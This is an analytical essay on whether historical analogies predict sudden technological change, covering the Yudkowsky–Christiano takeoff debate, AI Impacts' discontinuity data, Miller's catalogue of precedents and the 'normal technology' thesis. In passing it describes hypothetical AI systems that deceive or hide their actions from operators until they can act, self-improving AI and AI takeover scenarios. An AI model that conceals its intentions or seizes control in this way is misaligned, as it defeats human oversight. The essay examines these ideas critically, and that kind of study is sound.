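# Whether historical analogies support predictions of sudden technological change

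## What the argument from history claims

Arguments from history about technological change use one or more past events to draw a conclusion about a technology whose full effects nobody has yet seen. Lately, most have been about artificial intelligence (AI). Conditions have stayed much the same for a long time, and the underlying question is whether that is a reason to expect them to stay that way.

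The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nearly all living Americans have known only physical safety under American dominance and an absence of truly radical technological change. Cowen called this a bubble "outside of history" and expected AI to end at least the absence of radical technological change. Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* that steady economic growth is also temporary. It feels normal because the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone can remember, but it cannot continue at that rate indefinitely.

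Most of the cases people cite fall into three groups. The first is fallen regimes. In Petrograd in October 1917, the Bolsheviks, a small and disciplined party, took over the telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations before their larger rivals could agree on a response. The second is fortifications that protect a country until they suddenly fail. In 1644, after rebels had captured Beijing and the Ming emperor had killed himself, the general Wu Sangui opened Shanhai Pass on the Great Wall to the Manchu army, which went on to found a new dynasty. James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long list of precedents for an AI catastrophe, includes both stories. The third group is biological. It includes the rise of humans over much stronger animals and the major evolutionary transitions, which are rare changes in how living things are organised or pass on information, such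 as the origin of complex cells.

People draw two opposite conclusions from this material. Miller concludes that a sudden loss of human control over advanced AI would follow a familiar pattern. Others infer that little will change, because the present order has outlasted many predictions of its end, or because societies have coped with every earlier upheaval. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) defends a careful version of the second conclusion. It reviews cases including writing, the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds none in which change permanently escaped the control of institutions, though it allows a small risk that AI will. The families do not correspond neatly to the conclusions. For example, the blogger Joan Westenberg uses the decline of the Ottoman Empire to argue that the rising trend lines of AI will not continue.

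Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AI will transform society are more about how history and technology develop than about the machines themselves. If so, it is worth examining the form of the historical argument before its examples.

### From a source case to a target case

Every argument of this sort compares a source case, a past event that people know well, with a target case, which is unknown. The reasoning is that if the source has features A and B, and the target has A, then the target will also have B. In Miller's use of Petrograd, A is a well-coordinated agent among larger but divided rivals, and B is that agent's sudden capture of power. On this argument, a very capable AI system would have A, so we should worry about B.

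The known similarities in such an argument support its conclusion without making it certain, and the strength of that support varies enormously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives two examples. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. Engineers, by contrast, can predict the stresses in a structure under twisting forces by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes.

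Mars resembles the Earth more than water in a pipe resembles a steel shaft, but the engineers' argument is much stronger than Reid's because the same equations govern both of their cases. Reid had no established link on Earth between having a moon and having inhabitants. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things themselves resemble each other. The Petrograd comparison can therefore work even if an AI system is nothing like a Bolshevik, but whatever allowed a small party to win there would have to operate in the AI case too.

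### Three different claims about sudden change

"History shows that things can change suddenly" might mean any of three things, and people often run them together.

Sudden technological change might mean a discontinuity, a single step that moves some measure far ahead of its past trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) gives the atomic bomb as an example. Explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than anything before them.

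Sudden change might also mean a change in growth rate, which is a lasting speed-up or slow-down in a trend and need not involve a jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, estimates that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The annual growth rates differ by about one percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice in a single year, but over a century the old rate yields slightly less than a doubling and the new one a fivefold increase. Jumps and changes in growth rate can also happen together. Grace thinks the first great Egyptian pyramid, which was much taller than every earlier structure, was the start of a short period of much faster growth in height.

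The remaining possibility is a threshold, a level at which smooth change in a cause produces an abrupt change in the effect. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster and flying steadily further, but their speed didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so, they crossed at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have beaten the trend for ships by only about six years. The jump in 1919 therefore included sixteen years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed.

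An event that involves a threshold can still be predictable. Someone who followed both the range and the speed of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming, and Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missiles.

Confusing these claims makes compatible statements look contradictory. Makrehchi lists nuclear weapons among the upheavals that societies absorbed, because ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. AI Impacts counts the same weapons as a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Both can be right, because Makrehchi is describing governments and AI Impacts is measuring the energy in a kilogram of explosive.

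In debates about AI, people tend to confuse speed with discontinuity when they discuss takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate the two ideas, since a continuous takeoff may still be very fast. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff as one in which capabilities rise dramatically within days or even hours, perhaps because AI systems get better at improving themselves. Such growth need not involve a jump. If the first doubling of some capability takes a year and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then in principle infinitely many doublings fit within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), although the capability still passes through every level on the way up.

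AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also concedes that self-improving AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, though there might be little difference to the people living through it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) Enormous consequences do not require a jump either. In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* Grace writes that AI could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thinks this less likely.

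### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, meaning the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. This gives a common unit for comparing jumps in different quantities, such as bridge length and explosive power.

In an invented example, a measure rises from 60 to 100 over twenty years, or 2 units a year, and a new device then takes it to 400 at once. At the old rate, that 300-unit gain would have taken 150 years, so the jump equals 150 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the time that passed since the previous record. If the device arrived five years after the measure reached 100, the jump is 145 years.

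However, the same two past figures also fit other curves. A measure that goes from 60 to 100 in twenty years could be growing exponentially, by about 2.6 per cent every year, which doubles it every 27 years. Going from 100 to 400 takes two doublings, so on this reading the same device represents a jump of about 54 years.

Past growth might also have been hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises as the measure grows. A simple hyperbola through 60 and 100 reaches 400 about 22 years after it passes 100 and becomes infinite after 30, so on this reading no device could be more than 30 years ahead of its time.

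AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large, so the invented device is a large discontinuity on a straight line and a moderate one on either curve. It assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. The choice of trend made a large difference for the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. With British warships standing in for ships in general, it was about 400 years ahead of its time on a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic trend, which fits the warships better.

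If a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, the method does not count the jump as discontinuous, because it subtracts the hundred years without progress. People at the time would still have called the change sudden. AI Impacts also sets aside measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters, because the first scooter is infinitely far ahead of the previous trend. Where past data are too sparse or erratic to show a clear trend, the researchers record the jump but do not call it "robust", a label they reserve for clear departures from an established trend. They acknowledge that deciding which jumps are robust is subjective.

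Arguments that cover much longer periods run into the same difficulty. The inventor Ray Kurzweil places the origin of life, the emergence of brains and the development of technology on a single accelerating curve that leads to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data, believes the curve is the middle of an S and will flatten out. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will flatten. Since the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, past data alone may not be enough to settle the matter.

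### What past cases could support

Even if the facts of a historical case are right and everyone agrees which kind of sudden change it involved, the case can support a prediction about AI in stronger or weaker ways.

The weakest useful result is an existence proof, a case that shows something can happen without showing how often it does. One case is enough to refute the claim that small groups never overthrow large states. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects such cases. Miller describes thirteen ways an artificial superintelligence could go wrong and finds precedents for each. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the fears are pure fantasy, but it shows very little about how probable these outcomes are. Someone who looks for successful seizures of power will find them whether they are common or rare, and will have no reason to count the plots that failed.

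An existence proof may also help answer one question but not another. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on whether AI will end the dominance of the keyboard, accepts the shifts from speech to writing and from manuscript to print as evidence of how large a change can be, but rejects them as evidence of how fast one will come.

A claim that breaks are frequent or rare requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class, the group of past cases with which a new case is counted. Forecasting from the class while ignoring the particulars of the new case is called taking the outside view. The method is sensible, but the forecast depends on which class is chosen. The base rate of large jumps among technologies is extremely low, in AI Impacts' judgement, but the rate looks alarming if AI is grouped with the arrivals of a more intelligent species,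 a class with hardly any members. The rate also depends on how the examples were selected. AI Impacts mostly investigated trends that it already suspected of containing jumps, so it treats the share it found as an upper bound.

A base rate also needs a time period. If a trend has one chance in a thousand of jumping in any given year, it has about a 26 per cent chance of jumping at least once in 300 years. It can therefore be true that a quarter of technologies jump at some point and that a particular one almost certainly won't jump next year, so a person who wants to alarm or reassure can choose which of the two to cite.

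Evidence that AI shares the feature that caused the earlier breaks would be much stronger than either of these. The class would then hardly matter, because we would have something like the engineers' equations. But it is hard to know which feature that was. Grace lists four things about the atomic bomb that might explain its leap: it drew on a newly discovered physical phenomenon, it had an enormous budget, scientists realised it was possible only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and a chain reaction has a threshold, because it needs a critical mass of material. AI plainly has massive spending, but it is much less clear whether anything in AI resembles a critical mass.

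The argument from human evolution has the same gap. Humans are far more successful than other apes despite the small evolutionary distance between them, so perhaps a modest improvement in an AI system will also bring a disproportionate gain in what it can do. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for what humans excel at, and that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them pool knowledge. If so, a similar jump in AI might come when systems begin to share what they learn, whatever the size of any one system.

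## The case that history warns of sudden breaks

Most people who use history as a warning argue that a smooth past is a poor guarantee of a smooth future, not that sudden breaks are common. They also argue that early versions of something may give little hint of what the finished version will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in September 2021 in a commentary on an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI killed everyone.

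### Precursors and their impact

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of Yudkowsky's commentary on an essay by Christiano and the conversation that followed. The essay starts from the premise that someone will have a very powerful AI before anyone has an incredibly powerful one. Yudkowsky answers that this may well be true but is no comfort, because you can find a continuous step in any process, and the world can still change abruptly for the people living in it.

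One of Yudkowsky's examples is the first nuclear reactor, or "pile", which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. Yudkowsky says an almost critical pile preceded it by only an hour or so. MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* explains the physics. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each old one leads to. Adding uranium raises that number smoothly, but the result changes completely at one. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation has 99 per cent as many as the last, there are almost certainly none left after a thousand generations, whereas at 101 per cent there are about 21 million.

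However, Fermi saw this threshold coming. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes a quantitative experiment in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and measurement. The pile's first run produced only about half a watt, and the first atomic bomb was more than two and a half years away. So the example shows an abrupt change in physical behaviour that the physicists could predict and that took years to affect anybody else. MIRI accepts that AI researchers are worse placed than Fermi, because nobody knows which quantity to measure or how close it is to a threshold.

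Yudkowsky's second example is the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, the Flyer. He says the brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. This example is less convincing, because their 1902 glider carried a pilot more than 600 feet, and the Flyer's longest flight on its first day was 852 feet. Powered flight began on a definite day, but in a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano said that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important. As it improved, aviation became more like an industry, with many more people working on it.

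The third example is 11 September 2001. Yudkowsky writes that there need not have been an earlier attack in which someone flew a small plane into a building and killed 100 people before the one that killed about 3,000. He wouldn't be surprised to find such a precursor, but he thinks the world's responses to the two events would still differ out of all proportion. The 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center supports his view, since it killed six people and did not lead to a war. The threshold here was in the public reaction, which is much harder to measure than a neutron count.

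All three examples support an objection to the next step in Christiano's reasoning, that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky calls this the false intuition that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the impact. He asks for an example of a company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

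The impact of a technology might lag far behind its development partly because its surroundings have thresholds of their own. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because the operators would catch it, but an AI that could hide everything would act. A small gain in skill would therefore take its behaviour from harmless to catastrophic, and its operators would have seen only the harmless part. Laws and institutions can have a similar effect. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save very little time, and economic statistics would not change until an AI could get round the remaining obstacles.

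In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. One year, the increase from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal. In a later year, the same rate of improvement takes the AI from 66 to 200 and transforms society.

The business examples are weaker than they look. Amazon and Bitcoin had no precursors even a tenth their size, but neither had a sudden impact. Bitcoin handled hardly any transactions in 2009, its first year, and Amazon did not make a full-year profit until 2003, nine years after its founding. Large online retailers also crowd out smaller rivals, which would explain why Amazon had no rival a tenth its size, even if a rival's ideas were nearly as good. These cases show that a close precursor may have little effect, but not that the effect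 arrives all at once when somebody adds the last idea.

Yudkowsky says he is offering his examples only as "non-ruled-out models", meaning possible histories in which the precursor had 95 per cent of the technology but nothing like 95 per cent of the impact. If even one such history is possible, Christiano's conclusion does not follow from his premise. But Yudkowsky also says he has trouble thinking of a clear case where the intuition holds, and a few examples cannot settle how often it does. His position is also hard to test before a break. If economic growth stays on trend right up to the break, he and someone who expects no break would both predict a calm decade, so a calm decade is not evidence for either view.

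### Miller's hundred precedents

James Miller's catalogue, published in January 2026, contains about a hundred cases for thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It is broader than Yudkowsky's argument, which uses a few cases against one inference, but much of its material is about danger and not sudden change.

| Risk from superintelligence | Some of Miller's precedents | What they support |
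|---|---|---|
| A stronger agent takes over | Petrograd in 1917, the Manchu conquest, the East India Company | Both: Petrograd was quick, the Company took generations |
| Almost any goal leads to seeking power | Revolutionaries who seize the army and the press, tumours | Danger |
| Hired power turns on its employer | The Praetorian Guard, the Janissaries, the Wagner rebellion of 2023 | Both: long dependence, then abrupt revolt |
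| Optimising the wrong measure | Soviet nail quotas, melamine in milk, credit ratings | Danger, though the ratings failure fed a sudden crisis in 2008 |
| Events outrun human control | The 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital, power-grid blackouts | Suddenness |
| Rewriting people's values | Fungi that steer ants, cults, slot machines | Danger |
| Competition drives out caution | Doping, overfishing, factory farming | Danger, usually slow |
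| Systems that run on suffering | The Congo Free State, the Gulag | Danger that lasts |
| Costs fall on bystanders | Leaded petrol, antibiotic resistance | Danger, usually slow |
| Leaders knowingly choose disaster | July 1914, Chernobyl, the Vietnam War | Both |
| Tests select for deceivers | Volkswagen's emissions software, Enron, cuckoos | Danger, with sudden discovery in some cases |
| Nobody dares switch the system off | The internet's routing protocol, the late Ottoman Empire | Persistence |
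| Goals drift from the founders' | Harvard, the Franciscans | Slow change |

Only the analogies about human control are mainly about speed. In 2012 a faulty software installation at the trading firm Knight Capital set off irrational trades that lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to find the fault. This is good evidence that automated systems can fail faster than people can step in. It is less clear that such failures can spread beyond one firm. The world outside Knight Capital carried on as usual, and in the flash crash of 2010 the stock market recovered much of its loss within minutes.

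Analogies to systems that nobody dares switch off even count against predictions of sudden breaks. Miller writes that European powers propped up the Ottoman Empire for decades because they feared the chaos of its collapse more than its weakness, and he expects people to keep a dangerous AI running for the same reason. Joan Westenberg uses the same empire's decline to argue that trends break. Both uses are legitimate, which suggests that the empire's history is little help in choosing between them.

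The catalogue also leaves out cases that went well. Ten of its entries describe hired soldiers or contractors who turned on their employers or got the better of them, but none describes the Swiss Guards who died defending the Tuileries palace for Louis XVI in 1792. Miller says he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and someone with the same help could presumably assemble a hundred examples of loyal mercenaries, honest auditors and safe reactors. The length of the list therefore doesn't show how often things go wrong.

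### History in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, no matter who builds it. In the book and its large online supplement, they use history mainly to show how people misjudge a break before and during it.

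The chapter on alarm in Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses Chernobyl and the *Titanic* to argue that people struggle to accept a supposedly impossible disaster even as it happens. Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project on the psychology of ethics, declined to judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone. They did agree that psychological pressures, including financial incentives and over-optimism, are driving AI developers to proceed recklessly. The two disasters show how people behave once a danger exists, but they don't help establish whether AI is such a danger.

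MIRI's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* gives the most detailed case in the supplement. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard later took his concern to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who took it to Fermi. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When asked what he meant, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

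MIRI draws two lessons. Someone can sometimes see before others, from the physics, that a drastic change is possible, and even an excellent scientist's first intuition about such changes may be a bad guide. MIRI rejects a third lesson, that every remote possibility deserves attention if it might kill us, because a 10 per cent chance is not remote.

The story suits MIRI's purposes, though the supplement runs two dates together. Szilard had his idea in 1933, but the exchange with Fermi took place in early 1939, after chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission. In 1933 Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction, so for more than five years he was right about the principle but lacked the fact that would have made his forecast urgent. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was not obviously foolish, since nobody had yet counted the neutrons that fission releases. A single outcome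 cannot show that it was too low, because events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. His "Nuts!" is harder to defend, though MIRI gives him credit for changing his mind.

MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) applies the point about precursors to public policy. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may never be an unmistakable warning. MIRI also doubts that people would respond well to one. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line because they understood every component. AI developers cannot do the same for a model's bad behaviour. The COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. The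 United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. If MIRI is right, a shock helps those who have prepared for it, whatever its cause.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these writings contain an argument of roughly this form:

1. Some past changes came abruptly for the people who lived through them, although something underneath was changing smoothly. History supports this well, and one case would be enough.
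2. Close precursors sometimes had very little effect, so anyone who watched only the effects got little warning. History supports this too, though the Flyer and Bitcoin are doubtful examples because their effects also took years to arrive.
3. Smooth progress in AI so far therefore does not guarantee a smooth future. This follows from the first two steps.
4. AI has some feature that will produce an abrupt change, such as a threshold in ability or a feedback loop in which AI systems build better ones. The cases above give no direct support. The nearest thing to historical evidence is the gap between apes and humans.
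5. AI will reach that point before people recognise it and respond. History suggests that people are often slow to respond, but it has nothing to offer on how near the point is.
6. A sudden break is therefore likely.

The first three steps are sound, and they answer a common reason for not worrying, that "it has always been gradual". The mistake is to go straight from the third step to the sixth. If the fourth and fifth steps each have an even chance of being right, a break has one chance in four. If each has one chance in ten, it has one in a hundred. These numbers are invented, but the examples of piles, aeroplanes and palace guards can't help anyone choose between them. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar concession in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, writing that his cases of conquest are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

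People who try to get a probability by choosing the right comparison end up playing what Alexander calls "reference class tennis". One side says AI will develop slowly because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will develop quickly because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky and Christiano both tried hard to avoid this and that neither quite managed it.

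A warning does not need a probability above one half. Rabi's answer to Fermi applies here, and a one-in-four chance of catastrophe would justify enormous effort. But that estimate would need support from something other than the list of past breaks.

### The reply from mechanism

Yudkowsky agrees with much of this. Alexander says Yudkowsky had already gone through most of the rival comparisons in 2013 and found them too contradictory to settle anything. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* bases the forecast on what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further an AI can improve by applying its present abilities to its own design.

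A simplified version of Yudkowsky's argument works like a nuclear pile. Suppose each unit of improvement enables the AI to find k further units. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + k + k² and so on, which is 2 units if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. History is used only to narrow the possible values of k. Yudkowsky's main example is that evolution reached human intelligence with fairly few genetic changes, which he takes as a lower bound on what small improvements in design can yield.

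This also gives Yudkowsky a reason to distrust old trends. Computer chips improved at the old pace while people were designing them. Minds that ran a million times faster would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why the old pace should continue if they did the designing. Christiano replies that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. In the simplified model, k would rise through 0.5 and 0.9 on its way to 1, and people could watch it rise, much as Fermi watched his pile. They would still need to know what to measure and to have more time than the hour Yudkowsky describes.

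Alexander finds the appeal to mechanism reasonable but complains that someone who has given up analogies should stop bringing up chimpanzees. The complaint is partly fair. Using the chimpanzee case to set a lower bound is different from using it to make a forecast, but the bound depends on the assumption that evolution and AI development search through similar possibilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that their main conclusion does not depend on suddenness. MIRI thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but says that AI would be just as deadly if it surpassed people slowly, and that thresholds mainly affect how soon people need to act. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* that their book is full of examples that "don't quite make sense", and that it gives two sentences to a rapid intelligence explosion on which everything else depends. Max Harms answered in *Contra Collier on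 IABIED* that the book's main scenario uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much, to avoid suggesting that the argument needs an explosion.

Collier argues that gradual progress would give people more than one attempt at making AI safe. Harms agrees that going slowly is good and that practice on weaker systems would help. But he thinks people can learn only a limited amount from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails about one strong enough to succeed.

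## The case that history favours continuous change

People who expect gradual change also appeal to history, and they have far more cases to choose from. Most machines worked poorly at first and took years to have much effect. Paul Christiano starts from this observation and expects AI to improve without a jump but still transform the world economy within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from it too, but they expect AI's effects to take decades, however quickly the technology improves.

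### Christiano's argument from weaker versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) relies on the two premises that Yudkowsky discussed, that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and that its effects will be almost as large. Christiano expects the weaker AI first because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that very powerful AI had already changed. He suggests, for example, that AI able to raise world output by 50 per cent in a year would come years, not months or decades, before AI able to double it in a year.

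Both premises assume that people are trying to build the technology. If thousands of companies want useful AI, someone will probably find and sell the intermediate versions first. Christiano, like AI Impacts, gives little weight to the gap between chimpanzees and humans for the same reason.

Christiano thinks, though he has not counted cases, that the argument for continuous change has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. That exception makes sense because a bomb needs a critical mass. It also shows that Yudkowsky's objection about precursors is sometimes right. Christiano says he would be fairly persuaded if the reasons to expect a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as they were for the bomb.

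Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, a prediction meant to make the disagreement testable. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, a rate that no large economy has sustained. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff only in contrast with something even faster. AI would also matter sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would change the economy before stronger ones arrived.

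*A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains a simple model that shows how little warning the test guarantees. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy develops like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
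| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would more than complete the doubling, so this world passes Christiano's test. But growth in year 2 is 7 per cent, a rate China managed for decades, and three years later the economy doubles in twelve months.

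The test also can't be settled until output doubles within a year, which would never happen if AI killed everyone first or if laws kept growth low. Christiano treats output as an indicator of other effects, including military ones, but an AI could gain power over governments or armies before economists saw any change in output.

### Whether general AI is a special case

Christiano's argument depends on AI having useful inferior versions, as other inventions do. AI Impacts examined the reasons people give for thinking AGI is different and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

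One reason to expect a sudden jump is that software is easy to copy. Once a single AGI exists, there could soon be millions, which looks like a jump in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts answers that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to every computer quickly, but on each one it replaces an audio player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

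Another argument for a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea, which somebody will discover all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and jumps have remained rare. A subtler argument is that machines' skills are uneven. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in all conditions, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might leap when such cars become common. But this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and people can usually use a new technology alongside the old way of working before it replaces them.

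These replies all rest on the same reasoning: many technologies have the feature in question and jumps are rare, so the feature seldom causes jumps. This works well for cheap copying, but it is much weaker for a feature that no earlier technology had, such as the ability to design a better version of itself. On AI that improves AI, AI Impacts can say only that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It would change its mind if someone found strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of current trends suggested one. The review's example of recent progress is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, so anyone who relies on the review now has to check again for such evidence.

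### Normal technology and the electric motor

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal", meaning that people can remain in control of it and that its large effects will take decades. This is a claim about society more than about machines. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they do not mean that AI is minor.

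In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide technological change into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, as firms, habits and laws adjust to it. Invention can be very quick. AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars also learn from practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually.

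The distinction also explains why people disagree about how quickly AI is spreading. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI's productivity paradox* (ITWeb) reports a similar gap in a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69 per cent of businesses used AI and 89 per cent had seen no effect on labour productivity over three years.

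Kapoor and Narayanan take electricity as their historical model, following the economist Paul David. Light bulbs were available by 1879 (History News Network), and New York and London had generating stations by the early 1880s. David (1990) found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. Electric motors then provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. David wrote that someone in 1900 might well have seen dynamos (electric generators) "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

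The delay had a physical cause. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Long shafts waste power, so owners stacked the machines on several floors close to the engine. When electricity came, most owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which was sensible but gained them little. In the 1920s they began to give each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put the whole factory on one floor and stop one machine without stopping the others. Managers also had to learn new ways of organising and training workers, mostly by trial and error.

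David and the economist Gavin Wright measured the result in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. American factories' output per unit of labour and capital together grew by less than 1 per cent a year for more than 25 years, then by about 6 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. In the terms used earlier, this is a change in growth rate. At those rates, productivity rises by at most 28 per cent over the first 25 years and by about 79 per cent over the next ten, so a projection of the old trend from 1919 would have been badly wrong. Electricity is therefore good evidence that large effects can take forty years to begin, but rather poor evidence that they are gradual once they do.

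Electricity is also only one case. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls it a good choice but gives equal weight to two others: the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by any radical new technology, and the boom from information technology, which faded after about ten years. Mint's *AI’s productivity promise* (2026) finds a hopeful trend in the same history, with a shorter wait for productivity gains after each new general-purpose technology. That trend depends on the date from which the wait is measured. Businesses could buy computers from the early 1950s, and the gains became visible in the 1990s, so measured from the early 1950s, computers took as long as electricity.

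Some inventions spread much faster. In June 1942 the United States had enough penicillin to treat about ten patients, and two years later manufacturers had 2.3 million doses ready for the Normandy landings. The war sped this up, but it also helped that doctors could use penicillin without reorganising their hospitals. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation that adoption is slow when users must reorganise. The forecast for AI therefore depends on how much reorganising AI requires, which we can't learn from the history of the electric motor.

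### What Narayanan and Kapoor have added since

In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two authors restated the thesis so that it predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. This avoids the common mistake of treating every disappointing model as support for the thesis. It also means that only evidence about AI's use and consequences can refute the thesis, not evidence about its abilities, however striking.

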